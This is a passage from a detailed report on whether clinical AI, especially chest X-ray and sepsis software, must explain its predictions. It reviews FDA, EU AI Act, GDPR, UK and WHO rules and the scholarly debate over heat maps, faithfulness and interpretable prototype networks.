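This is sensible advice, and the experiments with wrong AI predictions support it. But the FDA doesn't specify which tests are appropriate. It is concerned with whether an explanation suits its users, which a manufacturer could examine by asking radiologists to interpret some heat maps. A plausible but unfaithful map could pass such a test, so the manufacturer would need to test faithfulness separately.

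The FDA recognizes that some models may not be fully explainable. It contrasts simple decision trees, which users can generally follow, with deep networks, for which a complete explanation may not be feasible even with full information about the inputs and weights. Users may then be unable to verify a recommendation for themselves. The FDA therefore has manufacturers test whether users can interpret the output and apply it correctly, in some cases through a clinical study that records how users acted on it.

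In the draft, the FDA treats shortcuts as a problem with data. It describes melanoma photographs that contain a ruler, and training sets in which a single instrument took all the images of diseased patients. It recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the training data. It also notes that a shortcut is particularly hard to find if the test data contain it too. This would probably happen with chest drains, even if the test data came from a new site.

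The draft includes a fictional example of a public summary, for software that uses a convolutional network to screen electrocardiograms (ECGs) for "Disease X". The software reports that the disease is present, that it is unlikely, or that the ECG is unusable. It gives no reason for an individual result, but the summary describes the 30,000 patients in the training data, 20% of whom had the disease, and gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 83%.

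These facts can help a doctor interpret a positive result. Among 1,000 patients like those in the training data, the software would correctly flag 174 of the 200 with the disease and wrongly flag 136 of the other 800. A positive result would be right 56% of the time (174/310), which matches the figure in the summary. If 2% of a clinic's patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity give about 17 correct alerts and 167 false ones per 1,000 patients. A positive result would then be right only about 9% of the time. The doctor can work this out without knowing how the network analysed the ECG.

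### Triage software

Triage software cannot show a heat map that points to the finding. The FDA's regulation for these devices, 21 CFR 892.2080, describes software that "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location" in the image, as quoted by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Under the FDA's product classification, the software also provides no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification. A company that wants to show radiologists where a suspected pneumothorax is would have to seek authorization for a different type of device.

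The restriction probably reflects what the manufacturer has to prove. An alert changes when a radiologist reads a scan, but a mark on the scan can also change how they read it, so the manufacturer would need to show how accurately radiologists diagnose with and without the mark.

Unlike the draft guidance, this regulation is binding. The FDA created the category in February 2018 for the first device of this kind and added it to the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2020 (FDA, 2020). It placed the devices in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and attached special controls, which are requirements specific to a device type.

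The special controls listed in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* require manufacturers to provide facts about performance, including the characteristics of the test data, the algorithm's accuracy and its effectiveness for triage, such as how much sooner clinicians review urgent scans. Manufacturers must also summarize analyses by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

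That last requirement could expose a shortcut without any explanation of the model. Comparing patients with and without chest drains exposed one in the network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. But the regulation doesn't mention chest drains, so someone would first have to recognize them as a relevant confounder.

### The exemption for decision support software

US law comes closest to demanding explanations in an exemption from device regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

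1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

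The FDA's current guidance on these criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but, like all FDA guidance, not binding. The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version and reissued it on 29 January with minor corrections. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics had objected that parts of the 2022 version went beyond the statute. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revisions incremental.

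The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's inputs, general method, training data and validation in plain language. These are again facts about the product, but the agency also wants clinicians to see relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing data, and says it helps them to understand how the software applied its logic to that patient. For a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure, this could mean showing which guideline criteria the patient meets.

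In one of the FDA's examples, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's written report and the patient's record. It fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The developer could correct this by providing something very like an explanation of each prediction.

The FDA doesn't say how to test whether the variables a tool displays are the ones that influenced its model. One developer might list the inputs with the largest Shapley values, while another might have a language model pick out the patient's best-known risk factors, and the two lists could look much the same. Clinicians could check either list against the patient's record but still not know whether those variables influenced the model.

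The guidance links the fourth criterion to automation bias, on the reasoning that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on the software. The evidence for this is weak. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, image-based explanations did not protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. Clinicians who can check a recommendation may not do so, or may miss an error when they do.

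Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so it cannot use the exemption however well it explains its output. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, scans, pathology slides, skin photographs, and pictures taken for non-medical purposes if the software analyses them for a medical one.

Radiology software can still avoid FDA oversight if it works only from text. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, if the diagnosis follows clinical guidelines and a clinician reviews and finalizes the text. Software that also produces the findings from the image remains subject to oversight. Products that draft whole reports from X-rays, such as Aidoc's First Read, are therefore devices.

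### A sepsis alert and a chest X-ray reader

Suppose a hospital's software takes a patient's temperature, white blood cell count and lactate level from the health record. It calculates a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sends the nurse an alert listing the three values. Suppose also that the list is faithful, meaning that these values did produce the alert.

Software that raises an alarm for sepsis would still be a device even if it explained the alarm better. The FDA considers the alarm a specific diagnostic output or directive, so the software fails the third criterion. It also fails the fourth, because a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm.

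The FDA treats a chest X-ray reader that marks abnormalities and assesses their severity as a device for other reasons.

| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Chest X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No analysis of images or signals | Met, if each input is a single measurement | Not met |
| 2. Works with medical information | Met, on the same condition | Not met |
| 3. Supports a decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Not met | Not met |
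| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Not met, because there is too little time | Could be met, but the software would still be a device |

The sepsis alert would also fail the first two criteria if it analysed repeated measurements, such as hourly heart rates, because the FDA counts these as a pattern.

Whether the FDA regulates software as a device can depend on how much time the clinician has, even when the inputs stay the same. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. The exemption therefore encourages developers to explain recommendations mainly where clinicians have time to think about them.

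### Disclosures for tools in health records

If the sepsis alert is part of certified health record software, a separate federal rule applies. ASTP/ONC, the office in the Department of Health and Human Services that runs the certification programme, finalized the rule in late 2023. Developers have had to comply since the beginning of 2025.

The rule requires developers to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). They include the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The office calls this disclosure a "model card". A hospital could learn from the card whether anyone had tested the sepsis tool on patients like its own, but not why the tool issued an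 alert for a particular patient.

ASTP/ONC has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Developers would also no longer have to follow certain risk management practices for predictive tools. The model card change is one of seven revisions to the programme's 60 certification criteria, and HTI-5 would remove another 34 criteria entirely. HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026, so the disclosure requirement remained in force then, and no final rule seems to have followed.

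The office argues that the cards have no demonstrated clinical utility and cites the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the cards to nutrition labels in its letter on the proposal.

The office's argument about the evidence has some merit. The FDA's draft guidance cites research showing that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, but more trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Still, clinical utility is a narrow test for information that hospitals also need when they choose and monitor software. A hospital can measure how well a sepsis tool performs on its own patients, but it cannot work out what data the tool was trained on. Without the rule, it would have to get that information through its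 contract with the developer.

### Explanations of individual predictions

No FDA regulation or federal health IT rule requires a saliency map or any other explanation of each prediction. The closest thing to a requirement is the fourth criterion for decision support software, but a developer can choose not to meet it and have the software regulated as a device instead. FDA reviewers can ask a manufacturer for more information about a particular device, and the agency may develop new expectations for software that writes explanations of its own outputs. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but it imposes no requirements.

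## What do European, British and international rules expect?

From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require makers of most AI imaging devices to design them so that hospitals can interpret the output. Lawyers disagree about whether this means explaining each prediction. The 2024 Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Device makers must also follow the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, and hospitals must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when they process patients' data.

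### Which devices are high-risk

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 6, AI software is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR, or a safety component of such a product.
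2. That product law requires an outside organisation to assess the product before sale.

The second condition depends on the device's class under the MDR. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher. Devices in these classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products for the EU market. Software that scores X-rays for pneumothorax is therefore high-risk under the AI Act. This does not change its class under the MDR, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) points out.

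Some clinical AI falls outside this definition. Under certain conditions, the MDR lets hospitals build devices for their own use without assessment by a notified body. A network that a hospital trained for its own use would apparently not be high-risk by this route, even if it gave the same score of 0.91 as a commercial product.

A 2026 amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health. This could affect AI inside scanners. For example, software that reduces noise in a CT image may look like performance optimisation, but it could endanger the patient if it smoothed away a small bleed.

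### Transparency and human oversight

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, so Article 13 gives patients nothing directly. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

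If a maker knows that its software misses more pneumothoraces in patients without a chest drain, it would have to disclose this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described the problem in 2019, so a maker that never checked for it would have trouble arguing that it was unforeseeable.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate, to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. But a radiologist can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong prediction. The maker has to include an assessment of its oversight measures in the technical documentation, but the Act does not specifically require a reader study that includes wrong predictions, which would be the most direct test of those measures.

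### The dispute over "interpret"

Scholars disagreed about Article 13 while the AI Act was still a draft. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal*, read the draft as setting minimum requirements for explainability, which developers would meet with technical explanations. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, concluded that the Act neither required explainable AI methods nor banned black-box models. The phrase about interpreting the output is almost unchanged in the final law.

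The argument for requiring explanations of single predictions starts from the word "output", since a radiologist has to interpret the score for one patient's X-ray. Article 14 supports this reading because the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard the output, and general facts about accuracy are of limited help in deciding whether one patient's score of 0.91 is wrong.

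The case that Article 13 does not require an explanation of every prediction is stronger. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems have no such ability. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those "available". Lawmakers also wrote an explicit right to an explanation into Article 86 but limited it to certain uses. These qualifications would make little sense if Article 13 already required an explanation every time.

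On this reading, a maker could comply by telling radiologists what a score of 0.91 means, how often such scores are wrong and when to distrust them. A maker that provides a heat map must also describe it accurately, because the instructions must be "correct". If the maker claims that the map shows why the network gave its score, it needs evidence that the map is faithful, not only that it overlaps with radiologists' outlines.

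### A chest X-ray product under the EU rules

Suppose a company launches new software in September 2028 that scores X-rays for pneumothorax and displays a Grad-CAM map. The company first has to classify the software under the MDR and show through a clinical evaluation that it is safe and performs as intended. The MDR has no rules specific to AI and doesn't require makers to explain predictions, but it requires them to reduce the risk of errors in use. A notified body then assesses the product. The company can use a single technical file for the MDR and the AI Act.

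| What the maker must provide | Main recipient | Example for the pneumothorax software |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and accuracy | Hospital | For adult chest X-rays; sensitivity and specificity |
| Circumstances that affect accuracy or create risks | Hospital | Misses more cases without a chest drain |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Hospital | Results by age and sex |
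| Information about input and data, when appropriate | Hospital | Accepted X-ray views; source of the training images |
| Ability to explain the output, where applicable | Hospital | What the heat map shows and what it leaves out |
| Oversight measures | Hospital | How to dismiss a finding; a warning about automation bias |
| Automatic event logs | Hospital and maker | When the software ran and which version |
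| General logic, design choices and test reports | Notified body | Network architecture; results at each test hospital |
| Clinical evaluation | Notified body | Evidence of performance in the intended patients |

Only the heat map concerns an individual X-ray, and the company must describe it only because the product includes one. The notified body receives more information about the model's logic than the hospital does, including the "relevance of the different parameters". If a network has millions of weights, the company can hardly explain the relevance of each one, so its description would probably cover the main inputs and design choices. A company that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

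In June 2025, the European Commission published *MDCG 2025-6*, the official guidance on applying the two laws together. It is a list of questions and answers from two advisory groups, one for medical devices and one for AI. According to GMP Publishing's *EU dual application of MDR IVDR and AI Act*, it covers human oversight and AI explainability, and distinguishes the AI Act's "deployer" from the MDR's "user". In the example, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the user, so the instructions have to work for both. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "interpret" means.

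### Dates and pending changes

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed that date to 2 August 2028. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III.

The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared by then, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so makers had no agreed technical method for meeting Article 13. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the amendments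 only gave more time and left in place what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems.

Many existing products may avoid the new duties for years. If a company sells the first copy of its software before August 2028, it can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A new user interface might not count as a significant change, but retraining the network on different data could. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. This deadline could apply to software for public hospitals, if they count as public authorities.

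The Commission can also reduce the AI Act's duties where product laws such as the MDR already give equal protection, and it must specify by August 2027 which requirements it will limit. Parts of Article 13 are obvious candidates, since device makers already have to write instructions for use. Article 14's provision on automation bias has no close counterpart in the MDR.

A bigger change may come from a reform of the MDR, proposed by the Commission on 16 December 2025, which would move medical devices to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I. The 2026 amendments did this for machinery, so most of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14, no longer applies to machinery directly. Lawmakers told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

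In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association warns against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in this way. Its members include companies that certify devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, unless the reform adds an equivalent of Article 13 to device law, the duty to make output interpretable could disappear before it applies.

The reform would also relax the classification rules for certain devices, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. A device that no longer needed a notified body would stop being high-risk under Article 6. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026), so devices remain under the AI Act for now.

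### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 is the only provision of the AI Act that gives individuals a right to an explanation, and it covers only systems listed in Annex III. Medical devices are normally classed as high-risk under Annex I, so Article 86 does not cover most imaging software.

| Clinical system | Covered by Article 86? |
|---|---|
| Decides who is eligible for public healthcare services, for a public authority | Yes |
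| Assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance | Yes |
| Classifies emergency calls or sends ambulances | Yes |
| Triages patients in emergency care | Yes |
| Moves urgent X-rays up a radiologist's list | Unclear |
| Scores a chest X-ray for pneumothorax | No |

It is unclear whether the phrase "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" covers software that ranks X-rays. The phrase fits software that ranks people arriving at an emergency department well. Software that ranks X-rays also affects which patients get attention first, but it may handle scans from the whole hospital and leaves decisions about care to doctors.

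The right applies only if the patient was also subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The hospital then has to explain the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", but not necessarily how the model computed its output. For a patient who waited too long, it could say that software suggested a low priority, a nurse confirmed it, and the main factors were normal blood pressure and oxygen levels.

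Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so patients will probably find it hard to use the right before then.

### Data protection law

The GDPR already applies and does not depend on a list of uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When such a decision is allowed, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For decisions based on health data, Article 22 generally requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

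In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what this information must include. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

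The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithfulness. A plausible account that a language model wrote afterwards would not meet that requirement if the scoring system had worked differently. The Court also suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This is easy for income or age. For an X-ray, the hospital would need something like a counterfactual image, and would face the difficulties that DeGrave and colleagues encountered when they made such images of moles.

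This right rarely applies to imaging AI, because a radiologist normally reads the X-ray and signs the report, so the decision is not based solely on automated processing. But a signature alone is not enough, because European data protection authorities expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In an earlier credit-scoring case, C-634/21, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always accept the software's answer, although the Court has not decided such a case.

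Two kinds of imaging software come closer to making automated decisions with a significant effect. Oxipit's ChestLink, which received a CE mark in 2022, can report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Triage software can move a patient's X-ray down the list before any doctor has looked at it. If the delay harms the patient, they could argue that the ranking was such a decision. A court might disagree, because a radiologist eventually reads the scan.

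### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical devices there and do not specifically require an explanation of an AI prediction. In its 2022 roadmap for software and AI, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) planned work on interpretability called Project Glass Box. The MHRA also co-wrote the 2024 transparency principles with the FDA and Health Canada.

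In 2024 the MHRA also launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators use real products to examine problems that existing rules handle poorly. Philips was one of the first participants, with software that writes the summary section of radiology reports. A hospital has to be able to tell whether a sentence in such a summary comes from the radiologist's findings or the model made it up. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

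UK data protection law now differs from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 and defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". It relaxed the restrictions on many automated decisions but kept stricter rules for those based on health data. If a radiologist approves hundreds of AI results a day, the dispute would therefore be over whether the radiologist's review was meaningful.

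### International principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the FDA, the EU and the MHRA, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They are not binding, but national regulators can build them into their own rules. One principle is that evaluation should focus on how the clinician and the AI perform together, instead of on the model alone. A heat map could be evaluated this way in a reader study, which would test its usefulness but not its faithfulness. Another principle is that users should get clear information, such as the device's intended use and known limitations.

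The World Health Organization (WHO) goes further in naming explanation as a goal. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, lists "transparency, explainability and intelligibility" as one of six ethical principles. The WHO asks that AI be explainable as far as possible and in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation, so a patient and a radiologist might need different explanations of the same output of 0.91. It also recognises that making a model more explainable may reduce its accuracy. Its 2023 guidance for regulators, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, places more emphasis on documentation, validation and data quality.

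## Should clinical AI be required to explain itself?

Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether medical AI should have to explain its predictions, especially if doing so makes it less accurate. They dispute both whether explanations work and what doctors owe their patients even if explanations do not improve care.

### Judging one patient's score

The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). As *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes it, explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not decide whether to believe its prediction about one patient. Doctors often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense, so they fall back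 on intuition. Even a correct account of how a model reached its answer would not show that the answer is true.

The premise that doctors cannot check the explanation is largely right for images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the network responded to the kidney's shape or to something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues reply that health records are different because each input has a clear meaning. If a tool bases its risk estimate on a patient's weight and glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible. A doctor might also notice that the tool treated a worrying lab result as harmless, and disregard its estimate for that patient. This is a good reply if the explanation accurately shows how the model used its inputs, since otherwise the doctor is checking reasons the model did not use.

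Cinà and colleagues also point out that doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a CT scan that suggests an infection in a patient whose blood test shows no sign of one. But researchers can measure how often a blood test is wrong, while they have no comparable figure for heat maps.

### False understanding

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) objects that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. The paper describes such an explanation as the product of a second algorithm that learns to imitate the first one's predictions. The reasons it gives may not be what produced the model's prediction, so investigators who trust them after a mistake may look for the cause in the wrong place.

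This description fits LIME but not Grad-CAM, which works from the network's own activations and gradients. The worry about false understanding still applies either way, because a radiologist can read too much into even an accurate map.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. This argument shows that a shorter explanation must leave something out, but not that it must be false. For example, "The score fell from 0.91 to 0.40 when we covered the chest drain" can be true without describing the rest of the network.

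Rudin's better argument is that an explanation model can reproduce another model's outputs without using the same evidence. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation model could reproduce most of the program's predictions using race, which could lead a judge to conclude wrongly that race was the reason for them.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, yet people rely on them anyway. They add that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with a black-box system alone. With the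 maps, experts in the study were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

This evidence counters the claim that unfaithful explanations can never help, but the comparison with human experts is less convincing. A radiologist can ask a colleague further questions, and the colleague can look at the scan again. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is motivated by fear of losing influence. The stated reason may be a good one, but finding the money would not change the manager's decision. Similarly, if an explanation mentions a pleural line but the score depends on a chest drain, a radiologist who relies on the explanation will wrongly expect the score to fall once the line has gone.

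### Treatments that nobody could explain

Babic and colleagues want regulators to look at how a device performs when its intended users work with it, instead of requiring explanations. They also want regulators to rely more on good clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They compare medical AI with prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts have examined it.

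Doctors have often relied on treatments before anyone knew how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

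The comparison with drugs is weakest where trials are missing. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for very few authorised AI devices, so a hospital that buys an unexplained device will often have no trial evidence for it either. This is a reason to demand trials, not to accept heat maps instead. Cinà and colleagues sensibly reject the idea that we must choose between trials and explanations. They suggest that explanations could save money on trials, because developers could discard a clinically implausible model before testing it on patients.

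Trials also measure average performance, which is a poor guide to how software will perform on an unusual patient. Suppose software is right for 95% of 1,960 ordinary patients but only half of 40 patients with a rare lung disease. Its overall accuracy is still 94.1%. Even if the researchers analysed the 40 patients separately, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 35% to 65%.

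A faithful explanation might reveal that the software had mistaken the rare disease for something else, but an unfaithful one gives the doctor no information about the unusual patient and may make the error more convincing. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2020 talk, Ghassemi wants a different kind of transparency, in which doctors know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. Explanations would still help auditors look for flaws and biases.

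Both sides can cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved lives. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could adjust the weight for asthma. Opponents of an explanation requirement can reply that the network's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. It was dangerous only if used to decide who needed that care, and developers could prevent this by testing and approving software only for specific decisions. That would work if someone had anticipated the problem, but a readable model gives people a chance to notice it even if nobody had.

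### Prototype networks

Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can understand from the start. Rudin calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate and proposes two possible rules. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

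The theoretical case is that many models can usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough for people to understand. Rudin acknowledges that it may be hard to find. The practical evidence comes mainly from data in which each input has a clear meaning. For example, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. An X-ray consists of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, so success with criminal records is weak evidence about radiology.

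For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks. During training, the network selects parts of training images as typical examples, or prototypes, of each class. It also learns a measure of similarity between image parts. When it receives a new image, it looks for parts that resemble its prototypes and adds up the evidence for each class:

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the similarity between part of the image and prototype *j*, and wⱼ is that prototype's weight.

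*IAIA-BL* (Barnett and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to the edges of breast masses on mammograms. An edge may be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards, which often indicates cancer). Suppose two prototypes of spiculated edges have weights of 2 and 1, and a new mass matches them with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. The "spiculated" score is (2 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.3) = 1.9. The radiologist can compare the matching parts of the mammogram with the prototypes that contributed to this score.

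In one published example, the network misclassified a spiculated mass as circumscribed. Its explanation highlighted the smooth edge at the top but not the spikes at the bottom, so a radiologist could see what the network had missed. This is more informative than a heat map alone, because the prototype also shows what the network compared the highlighted edge with.

On 75 test cases, the prototype network's AUC for malignancy was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.94). VGG-16, an ordinary deep network, reached 0.87 (0.82 to 0.93), and a benchmark labelled "radiologist estimate" reached 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97). VGG-16's interval lies entirely within the prototype network's, so the test does not establish whether interpretability reduced accuracy. Under Rudin's stricter rule, a regulator would need a much larger test to decide whether the two models performed equally well. A successor, *FPN-IAIA-BL*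 (2024), learns prototypes at several scales to pick out finer details of a lesion's edge.

Prototype networks also show that Babic and colleagues exaggerate when they say that requiring interpretability would essentially mean giving up deep learning. But only the final sum of similarities is easy to read. A deep network still computes those similarities, and the sum doesn't show why the network considers two edges alike. Even a faithful sum may not help the reader much. Similar explanations brought no clear benefit to the sonographers whom Nicolson and colleagues tested. In an experiment mentioned in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report, people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when it was a black box.

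In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote prefers interpretability by design to post-hoc explanation or reliance on a model's track record. Grote's criteria are whether the model will work on new patients and whether it helps clinicians make good decisions, both of which can be tested.

### What patients want to know

Patients might have a right to an explanation even if explanations did not make diagnoses more accurate. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) accept that patients can reasonably ask for reasons but doubt that current methods supply the right ones. They argue that what counts as an explanation depends on what the person wants to find out. For example, "all men are mortal" is true but doesn't help someone who asks why Jones died. They discuss three concerns that might lead a patient to ask about AI advice.

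| Patient's concern | Possible question | What the doctor needs to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "How sure are you?" | How accurate the AI is, and why the doctor followed or rejected its advice |
| Surprise | "My neighbour has the same symptoms, so why is my diagnosis different?" | Why the evidence does not support the diagnosis the patient expected |
| Suspicion | "Who made this software, and do they have a conflict of interest?" | Who developed the software and how they tested it |

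Heat maps and LIME explain individual predictions, so Ploug and Holm are wrong to say that current methods mostly explain a system in general. But their conclusion holds without that claim. A heat map over the right lung does not tell a patient why the diagnosis is a pneumothorax instead of the pulled muscle they expected. A suspicious patient may want to contest the diagnosis, which could require a second opinion. A radiologist can give one without knowing how the network reached its score, ideally before seeing it.

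Legal responsibility is another reason to want explanations. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* links explanations to patients' informed choices and doctors' liability, and recommends that doctors be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. Explanations used for this purpose must be faithful, because a false reconstruction could lead a court to blame the wrong person. The same paper finds all current approaches somewhat unsatisfactory.

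*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026, *Michigan Law Review*) proposes requiring doctors to tell patients when AI has played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, rather than serving as a background tool. The proposal avoids the problem of faithfulness because it would not require a technical explanation. It also would not give patients a veto over AI or guarantee them a diagnosis made only by humans.

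Rodriguez bases the proposal on the US standard for informed consent in *Canterbury v. Spence*, under which doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to a decision about care. US courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's participation and the outsourcing of a scan reading as relevant to patients' autonomy. By analogy, patients should know when software helped to rule out a tumour.

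The analogy is reasonable, but a patient who learns that a different surgeon will operate can usually refuse or wait. Without a veto, a patient who objects to AI may have to choose between accepting it and going elsewhere. The disclosure could still prompt questions or a request for a second opinion. Hospitals would also have to decide what counts as meaningful. Software that marks a suspected tumour probably qualifies, but software that only moves a scan up the queue is a less clear case. If nearly every scan involves AI, patients could come to ignore the disclosure.

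### Evidence and values

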